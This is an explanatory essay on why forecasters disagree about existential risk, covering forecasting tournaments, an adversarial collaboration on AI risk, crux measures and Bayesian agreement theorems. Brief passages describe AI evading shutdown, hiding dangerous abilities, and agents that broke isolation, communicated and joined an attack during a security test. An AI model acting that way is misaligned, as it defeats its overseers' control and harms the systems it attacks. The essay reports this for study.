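Someone who hears only that the pooled risk is 10% can't tell that nobody in the group believes 10%. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, discuss an estimate that puts the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. They say that policymakers and journalists tend to replace such a range with its middle or one of its ends, or to ignore the risk because so little is known about it. Rowe and Beard conclude instead that an upper bound as high as 7% is itself a reason to pay attention.

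Elkin and Pettigrew describe an alternative that keeps the range. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the group's opinion can be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. For the two AI groups, the interval would run from 0.12% to 20%. This describes the disagreement accurately, but it may not be enough for a funder to make a decision. A project that removes a hundredth of the risk for $1 billion is a better buy than bednets if the risk is 20%, but a worse one if it is 0.12%.

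Knowing the spread of estimates can also change what the funder should buy. Suppose she thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, and a study could show which one is. Without the study, she funds the project because it is excellent value at the pooled estimate of 10%. If the study supports the sceptics, she can buy bednets instead and save 250,000 lives rather than 96,000. There is a 50% chance of this, so the study is worth 77,000 expected lives, or about $308 million at the bednet price. If she knew only the pooled estimate, she would have no reason to pay for the study.

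## What happened when opposed groups were made to debate

No study can yet show which group is right about AI, so researchers have instead paid people who disagree about extinction risk to debate each other, and checked whether their estimates move. The first large attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biology, climate, nuclear war or existential risk in general.

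Participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. According to the institute and Rose Hadshar, the process rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. On questions that nobody can check for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will say.

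| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and the experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. The experts also gave higher figures for nuclear war and pandemics, but the gap was widest for AI. Months of discussion hardly narrowed it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much, although both had a financial incentive to do so. All of these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what the same people think now.

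### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Participants also forecast nearer events, partly so the institute could check whether good short-range forecasters hold particular views about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts.

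| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

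Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for the superforecasters. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a tendency among specialists to expect a lot of the technology they study, rather than a better understanding of AI that would justify giving their 3% more trust.

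A funder might still treat the four AI results as a test of the two groups. Each result was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65, but unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four, so the right figure is much lower. If the funder began by giving the two groups equal weight, even a ratio of 65 would raise her average estimate of extinction risk from AI only from 1.7% to about 3%, because an average can't exceed the highest estimate in it.

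*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, reports correlations close to zero between individuals' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks, so accuracy didn't favour either side. The kind of question may be part of the reason. Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but not two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions mostly reward people for expecting things to go on as before, which is the expectation in dispute when the two sides disagree about extinction.

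### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Several readers thought the tournament had been a poor debate. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other topics, wasn't enough time to absorb them. One participant reported that discussion in the teams had tailed off. Another said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

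The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and one topic. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents try to agree in advance on the evidence that would change their minds. The findings appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 members of the worried group were researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the initial gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

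For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also met by video in pairs, one sceptic with one worried participant, and had to summarise each other's views before looking for something that might settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 170. Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, by a total of 55 percentage points. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, accounted for 38 of those points, and they cited how politicians and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

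Discussion and new reading did change a few participants' forecasts. One worried participant went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that early humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than expected. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to bad outcomes in which AI takes control without killing everyone.

Among the sceptics, five estimates rose for substantive reasons and four fell. The group's mean fell, but its median rose. One sceptic thought there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards. He realised this meant his forecast was already too low, so he multiplied it by ten. Later he multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The lowest figure, 1 in a billion, was a typo for 1 in a million.

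It is not unusual for opposed groups to change their views this little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Most of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, which nobody can do for extinction.

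### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap:

- the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments
- they expected different things to happen by 2030
- they expected different things to happen in the longer run
- they disagreed about how to reason, on far more than AI

Misunderstanding seems the least likely of these. At the end of the project, each participant listed the three best arguments for each side. The worried group summarised the sceptics' case as being that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics had given the same arguments. They also described the worried group's case well, including the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (the alignment problem).

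The study's summary calls this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, and its conclusion calls it strong. Moderate seems right, because a person can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and three of the 11 worried participants were dissatisfied with the other group. The sceptics also put in more than twice as many hours as the worried group, and the organisers gave them a reading list on the dangers of AI and question-and-answer sessions with specialists. So the project was a more thorough test of whether studying the worried group's arguments would persuade the sceptics than of the reverse.

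### Value of information

If the groups understood each other, perhaps they disagreed about what would happen in the next few years. To test this, the organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030.

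A good crux has to be informative and also has a reasonable chance of going either way. A crux that would raise someone's estimate tenfold is of little use if she is sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two requirements in a measure called value of information. It is the amount by which a person expects her log score on the main question to improve once she learns the answer to the crux. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux,

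value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(p, q) is the average log-score loss, discussed earlier under scoring rules, for someone who says q when the right probability is p. The formula therefore measures how much she would lose by keeping her old estimate.

For example, a forecaster might give the catastrophe a 20% chance and think there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast of the catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, and the weighted average is 0.0045. The most she could learn from any question is 0.217, which she would get by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux gives her about 2% of that maximum.

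The comparison with an oracle is needed because the sceptics' own forecasts imply that they have very little to learn. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, perfect knowledge is worth only 0.0034, about a seventieth of its value to someone at 25%.

The cruxes scored poorly on this scale. The best one for the sceptics, by median, was worth 1.15% as much as an oracle, and the best one resolving by 2030 for the worried group was worth 2.43%. When each participant picks a personal favourite, the medians rise to 9.5% for the sceptics and 5.3% for the worried group. Six questions were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including two that people argue about a great deal: whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

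| Crux, by 2030 | Chance: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
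| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

(Every figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row needn't fit together exactly.)

With 11 people in each group, chance could easily change the order of the cruxes. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their participants, only a few rankings held up, and most of the order for the sceptics was noise. One result that did hold up was that the alignment researchers' question ranked high for the worried group.

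The answers also depended on how long people thought. Participants predicted twice how high they would put the risk if AI caused a pair of escalating disasters, once with ten minutes to answer and once with about an hour. The worried group's median was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the slow one, which was below their starting point. Individual answers in the slow version ranged from 6% to 90%. Nobody has shown that people can forecast their own future opinions well, and these numbers give some reason to doubt that they can.

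### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. The researchers' other measure, value of discrimination, is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer to a crux. To measure disagreement, they add the penalty each person would suffer if the other were right. For two people at p and q, this simplifies to

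disagreement = (p − q) × log(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

A question's value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the question is resolved. The question is a convergent crux if this value is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative. The calculation needs a single probability for the crux, so the researchers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

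The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. The researchers illustrate it with Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the worried group.

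| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The pooled chance of the finding is 22.2%, so the expected gap afterwards is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

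That is 1.0 points less than now, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%. Their percentage, 5.35%, is correct for the logarithmic measure of disagreement, but they apply it to the gap of 22.7 points, which is on a different scale. On either figure, the best crux anyone found leaves about 95% of the disagreement in place.

Even the expected one-point narrowing depends on pooling the forecasts. With Yael's own 31.5% for the crux, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can consistently expect her own estimate to move in a particular direction (the sceptic who multiplied his forecast by ten had noticed this too). If Blake's 15% is right, the gap should shrink by 1.8 points. The pair are expected to converge only because they disagree about how likely the finding is, and using the pooled figure means assuming that Yael is somewhat too pessimistic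 about it.

For Blake and Yael, the convergent crux would narrow the gap if evaluators had found nothing alarming by 2030, because Yael would then lower her estimate by 3.5 points. An alarming finding would widen the gap by more than seven points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, and one called Kim from 0.02% to 5%, but these sceptics thought the finding so unlikely that it adds little to the expected change.

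Participants would not all change their forecasts in the same direction. Ume, in the worried group, would drop from 60% to 3% if evaluators found these abilities. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have them would probably hide them, so a system that displayed them was more likely to be safe. Other participants distrusted the wording. Ash thought the conditions could come true "in an underwhelming way", and Eve thought safety organisations had an incentive to announce that the conditions had been met.

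### Cruxes that would drive people apart

The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030. Riley, who put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, would lower it to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, the sceptic, would stay at 1 in a billion either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would do this and Claire thought there was a 1% chance, which gives a pooled probability of 4.8%. The most likely result is therefore that Riley's estimate rises, and the expected gap between the two grows from 30 percentage points to about 32.9.

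Participants also disagreed about how some events should change their estimates. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. If it did, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. Even members of the worried group disagreed with each other. Vincent would go from 30% to 60%, because growth that fast would show that AI had become extremely powerful. Stella would go from 10% to 1%, because only production under human control counted towards the question, so such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. If both accepted that this growth had happened, the gap between them would widen from 20 percentage points to 59.

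### What has happened to the cruxes since

At least one crux has come true early. The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The sceptics had thought this crux twice as likely to come true as the worried group had.

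The participants forecast that such proof would hardly change their estimates. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's would be slightly lower than if no such proof had appeared. But they were guessing in 2023 how they would react, and they had already guessed wrong about politics. Members of the worried group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them within weeks because politicians had started to pay attention.

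Another crux was whether AI would forecast more accurately in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters. In 2023 the sceptics gave this a 19% chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a later survey, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on the ForecastBench test by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. The two questions set different standards, so the answers don't prove that anyone has changed their mind. Still, people can evidently expect rapid progress in AI and think extinction very unlikely. In 2023 the sceptics said that losing to AI at forecasting would raise their median estimate of extinction risk from 0.10% to 0.20%.

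Evaluators have reported behaviour close to the dangerous abilities that the METR question describes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This shows that the agents could get round restrictions, but it doesn't by itself establish that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation, all of which the question requires.

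The 2025 follow-up scored forecasts from 2022, so it can't show how the two groups' long-run estimates have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute has started a panel that it surveys repeatedly about AI. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that the institute had reported some answers as probabilities although it hadn't asked for probabilities, and the institute changed its wording. A comparison of long-run estimates could easily go wrong in a similar way. A fair comparison with 2023 would require asking people from both camps the same question about existential catastrophe by 2100.

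### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

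At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

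(The last row comes from a separate median, which is why the sceptics' column doesn't add up.)

The totals of 30% and 40% are close for groups whose main estimates differ by a factor of about 170, but they consist mostly of different outcomes. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the survey's three routes to extinction add up to about 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their figure for all the bad outcomes. Most of the rest is the chance of a world where people survive but are miserable. When the worried group's medians are added up in the same way, extinction makes up about two thirds of the total.

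Timing also matters to a funder, because a grant made this year has some chance of affecting a disaster in 2045 but very little chance of affecting one in 2700. Two people who both put the risk at 30% over a thousand years can therefore still disagree about whether the grant is worth making. The survey does show that the sceptics are not confident that AI will turn out well, and many described their own figures as worryingly high.

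### Whose reasoning to trust

The remaining difference is in how the two groups reason about anything unfamiliar. Earlier sections described two signs of this, the worried group's habit of treating failure as the default and the disagreement over which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general. Blake compared the worried group's scenarios to the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Members of the worried group thought they could learn little from past cases about something so new.

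The cruxes give some direct evidence that the groups distrusted each other's judgement. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers was 2.43% as informative as an oracle for the median worried participant and uninformative for the median sceptic. Gus, a sceptic, said the alignment researchers thought so differently from him that he wasn't sure their change of mind should affect his view. The worried group's distrust of superforecasters was milder. The question about whether superforecasters would change their minds was 0.43% as informative as an oracle for the worried group and 1.15% for the sceptics.

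Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds on learning new ones, so they take the lack of change as a sign that the disagreement goes deeper. That inference is weak, as they partly concede, because eight weeks of reading and discussion supplied few new facts about what AI will do. The groups may differ in training, temperament or social circles. For example, the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines, and some early readers wondered whether the worried group was more open to new experiences. The project wasn't set up to separate these possibilities, and it doesn't show whether the same people would split the same way over pandemics or nuclear war.

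### Risk under a policy and the effect of a policy

Both projects asked participants how high the risk is, but not how much a particular grant, law or research project would change it. Some of the cruxes look like questions about such changes, including whether the US government would adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030. The worried group's median estimate of the risk was 18% if it did and 27.8% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.10% and 0.14%.

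The difference of nearly ten percentage points can't be taken as the worried group's estimate of how much risk the policies remove, because most participants seem to have considered everything that news of the policies passing would tell them about the world in 2030. A government that has passed five such laws may also be careful in other ways, which would make the laws look more effective than they are. Or it may have passed them because AI had already done something frightening, which would make them look less effective or even harmful. To isolate the policies' effect, the researchers would have had to ask about a government that adopts them at once while everything else stays the same, as Karger and colleagues did with policies on COVID-19.

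## When evidence or argument can close the gap, and when the decision does not need it

The participants in the 2023 study read the same arguments and knew each other's forecasts, but the two groups' medians still ended about 170-fold apart. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people can't have different credences in a claim if they start from the same prior and their current credences are common knowledge between them, even when they have seen quite different evidence.

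Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people can usually make their credences common knowledge by telling them to each other and trusting the answers. In Aumann's example, every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start. Each person tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Each can work out from these numbers what the other saw, so both move to 1/2.

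Agreement takes longer if neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. A credence of 2/3 could come from three heads in four tosses or from a different number of tosses, so the listener can't tell how much evidence it is based on. Both people revise a little, announce their new credences and revise again. Aumann's result implies that they will continue until they agree.

Knowing each other's credences isn't enough to close the gap. Suppose the truth is one of four equally likely cases, A, B, C and D, and two people are estimating the probability that it is either A or D. The first learns only which pair it is in, A and B or C and D. The second learns only whether it is D. If the truth is A, the first says 1/2 and the second says 1/3, and each could have predicted the other's answer. But the second person can't rule out C, and in that case the first wouldn't have known what the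 second would say. Once they speak, the gap closes. If the first person had learned that the truth was C or D, hearing 1/3 would have ruled out D and lowered their credence to zero. The first person stays at 1/2, so the second learns that the truth is A or B and moves to 1/2 too.

Forecasters can easily announce their numbers, so if they keep disagreeing, they have different priors or don't trust each other's reasoning. Aumann notes that people who respect each other often disagree strongly about probabilities, and he takes this as some evidence against the view that everyone rationally shares a prior. He doesn't consider it conclusive, because people can respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic bias. The 2023 study found signs of both different priors and distrust.

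### Why more shared evidence may not be enough

People who start with different priors can still come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people watch the same endless stream of evidence, their forecasts of what comes next will converge, provided that they agree at the start on what is possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain the condition this way in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. Mathematicians call it absolute continuity, which means that if one person gives an event a probability of exactly zero, so does the other. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* adds that if the condition holds in only one direction, only one of the two people can be sure of convergence.

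People can disagree widely and still meet the condition. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two people who assign probabilities of 99% and 1% can satisfy it, but two who assign zero and 1 in a million can't. So a sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at 1 in a million could come to agree with someone who puts it at 20%, given enough evidence.

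However, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and a limited amount of shared evidence can push reasonable people further apart. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, two polling experts forecast an election between two parties. One gives the first party a 42% chance and the other gives it 58%. Then both learn who won the primaries. The first expert considers the first party's nominee its weaker candidate and lowers the forecast to 33%, while the second considers her its stronger one and raises the forecast to 67%, and neither has made a mistake. This polarisation happens whenever the likelihood ratio of the evidence is below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the person with the higher one.

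Disagreement about what evidence means can survive an unlimited amount of it. Suppose Maya and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and they count the years in which it has a near miss. Maya expects near misses in 60% of years if it is dangerous and in 40% if it is safe. Tom expects the reverse, because he thinks frequent alarms keep people careful. Each gives the other's theory a 10% chance of being right. Over thousands of years, the rate settles at 60%. Maya now puts the chance of danger at 90% and Tom puts it at 10%. They agree about how many near misses to expect next century, as Blackwell and Dubins would predict, but more years at the same rate won't change either estimate of the danger.

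Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that very little doubt about what evidence means can prevent two people from eventually agreeing. In the standard model of learning, people know how probable each observation is if a claim is true and if it is false, and they eventually agree. But for every such model, some tiny amount of doubt about these probabilities makes both people nearly certain that they will end up significantly apart. Agreement is fragile if people's doubts about extreme possibilities tail off slowly, but can survive if they tail off fast. People's views may also be close for a long time before they separate.

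Their example is a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Evidence about AI can change its meaning in the same way. It would have for Ume in the 2023 study, because Ume expected a really dangerous system to hide its abilities.

### Whether a prior needs a defence

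If people disagree because their priors differ, they can still ask where those priors came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. He argues that they can't attribute this to different priors unless they also disagree about how those priors arose.

Hanson's pre-rationality condition requires a person's prior to match what she would believe if she started with a view about how people acquire priors and then learned which ones she and others had received. Suppose an astronomer thinks that he and his colleague could just as easily have received each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe. Then the condition requires their priors to be the same. To keep a different one, he has to believe that his own came from a process more likely to produce accurate priors.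 Genetic differences can't justify that belief. If optimism is inherited, a woman may get it when her brother doesn't, but not because her circumstances give her more reason to be optimistic.

A forecaster could apply this to extinction by asking whether she would still say 20% if her first job had been at a forecasting company instead of an AI safety group. If she wouldn't, and the danger from AI didn't influence which job she got, she has no obvious reason to prefer her actual starting point. If the job taught her a great deal about AI, what she learned is evidence that she can try to share.

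The forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example that the programmer Wei Dai raised against Hanson. A robot will believe either that coins land heads two thirds of the time or that they do so one third of the time, and its programmer flips a coin to decide which. Hanson's condition seems to require the robot to treat that flip as information about all other coins, although it tells the robot nothing about them. The robot can keep the belief it was given without breaking any law of probability. Wei Dai also complained that Hanson doesn't explain how someone with a badly caused prior should repair it. Hanson replied that he was proposing one constraint on rational belief, and that a complete method was too much to ask for all at once.

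Morris (1995) raises a broader doubt by asking why economists, who accept that people have their own preferences, have been so reluctant to accept that people have their own probabilities. The analogy is imperfect, because preferences, unlike beliefs, can't turn out to be false. Even so, Hanson's argument works better as a challenge than as a procedure. It gives both sides a reason to examine how they were recruited and trained, and specialists on extinction plainly select themselves to some extent. But someone who accepts that her prior is arbitrary still doesn't know which number to replace it with.

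### What eighty years of survival can show

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant at r, the probability of surviving that long is (1 − r)^80.

| Yearly risk | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 99.99% |

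Survival since 1945 favours a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100 by a factor of only 2.2. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 would now give the lower one a probability of 69%. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the factor is 1.07, which is almost no evidence. It would take about 2,600 years of survival to reach a factor of ten. Yet people argue fiercely about the difference between these two rates, which come to roughly 10% and 1% per century.

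The record may be even weaker evidence than this, because extinction leaves no observers. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the safety case for the collider. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from being here.

Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, using an example about fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so catching only long fish normally gives her no evidence about short ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no short fish, even though she couldn't have caught one. In the same way, humanity's survival over many generations is evidence that fatal disasters are rare. Thomas accepts that if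 we take our survival for granted, the true rate of potentially fatal events is probably higher than the observed rate. But our survival is also evidence for a lower rate, and the two effects cancel out.

Thomas seems right that we should reason from the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence. For risks that humans create, though, it makes little difference whether he is right. Eighty years of survival favours the lower of the first two rates by a factor of 2.2 if Thomas is right, and by a factor closer to 1 if Ćirković and colleagues are.

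### Natural risks, where the record is long enough

The same reasoning is more powerful when the record is long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, consider all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be below 1 in a million, so they regard a lower risk as almost guaranteed. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If the whole genus *Homo* counts, the record is two million years long and the 1 in 87,000 bound becomes 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. That matches Ord's own estimate for natural risks, 1 in 10,000 per century, but he co-wrote the paper, so the two figures aren't independent.

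They also checked whether survivorship bias could undermine the result. It may be that only a species with a long history can study its past, so every species that does so would see a long record. If that ability arises by chance in a single step, the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, because when extinction is frequent, the few species that develop the ability do so quickly and see a short record. The bounds fail only if the ability requires a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years, which they find implausible. Extinction rates for mammals and for other human species are consistent with their result.

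This evidence can settle an argument over whether the risk of natural extinction is as high as 1% per century, because at that rate humanity would have had only about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving the past 2,000 centuries. But the bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. It gives no comparable assurance about nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, which our ancestors didn't face. Natural diseases that can now spread by aeroplane are somewhere in between.

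### Why nobody can test an effect on extinction directly

An effect on risk is harder still to observe. Suppose the baseline risk is 1 in 6 and a project lowers it by 1 in 100,000. Imagine that researchers could run history many times, with the project in half of the runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% standard of significance, the number of histories they would need in each half is about

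7.85 × 2 × (1/6) × (5/6) ÷ (1/100,000)² ≈ 22 billion

Researchers can study the steps on the way to such an effect instead. In his review of funding thresholds, Sempere called randomised trials impossible for extinction itself and recommended estimating intermediate outputs, together with sanity checks. For example, someone could compare applicants who were barely accepted to a fellowship that trains researchers with those who were barely rejected. If the fellowship raises the share who go on to do useful research from 30% to 40%, about 350 people in each group would be enough to detect the increase. Sempere was less hopeful about lobbying. Researchers could in principle check whether it gets laws passed, but most projects of this kind offer very few cases to compare.

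Such a study narrows only one part of the estimate. Suppose two funders disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much the fellowship lowers extinction risk, because they differ tenfold over how many researchers it produces and a hundredfold over how much each researcher lowers the risk. Even a perfect study of the applicants would leave them a hundredfold apart. Sempere notes that funders who want to compare a number of researchers with a number of laws need to know what each is worth, so they must still estimate effects on extinction risk or rely on their own judgement.

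### Which disputes can be settled

The disagreements described so far respond to different remedies.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | Size of the gap | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different events or periods | Ord's estimates for a full-scale nuclear war and for an existential catastrophe caused by one | 50-fold | Stating the event and the period |
| An arithmetical error | Reading a 1% proportional cut as a full percentage point when the baseline is 0.1% | 1,000-fold | Redoing the calculation |
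| An unmeasured intermediate step | The chance that laboratory work on dangerous flu viruses starts a pandemic | More than 10 million-fold | Records of laboratory infections and failures of containment |
| Different reference classes | Humanity's own history, or that of the large mammals it displaced | More than 600-fold | Nothing available so far |

The size of a gap is a poor guide to how hard it will be to close. The largest gap in the table concerns accidents that laboratories could count, while the argument over reference classes involves a much smaller factor and has no obvious end. It makes sense to check definitions and arithmetic first, since that takes almost no effort. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 may find that a factor of 50 comes from describing different events, which leaves a factor of 200 to argue about.

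It can be hard to tell which remedy a dispute needs. Whether Bostrom made the error Thorstad describes in valuing a tiny cut in risk depends on how dangerous later centuries will be, even though Thorstad's criticism looks like a correction of arithmetic. That is the question behind the time of perils hypothesis, and data can help with part of it. If the risk from some technology falls over the next fifty years, people may be able to see accidents and near misses become rarer, but they can't observe in that time that the risk will stay low for a million years.

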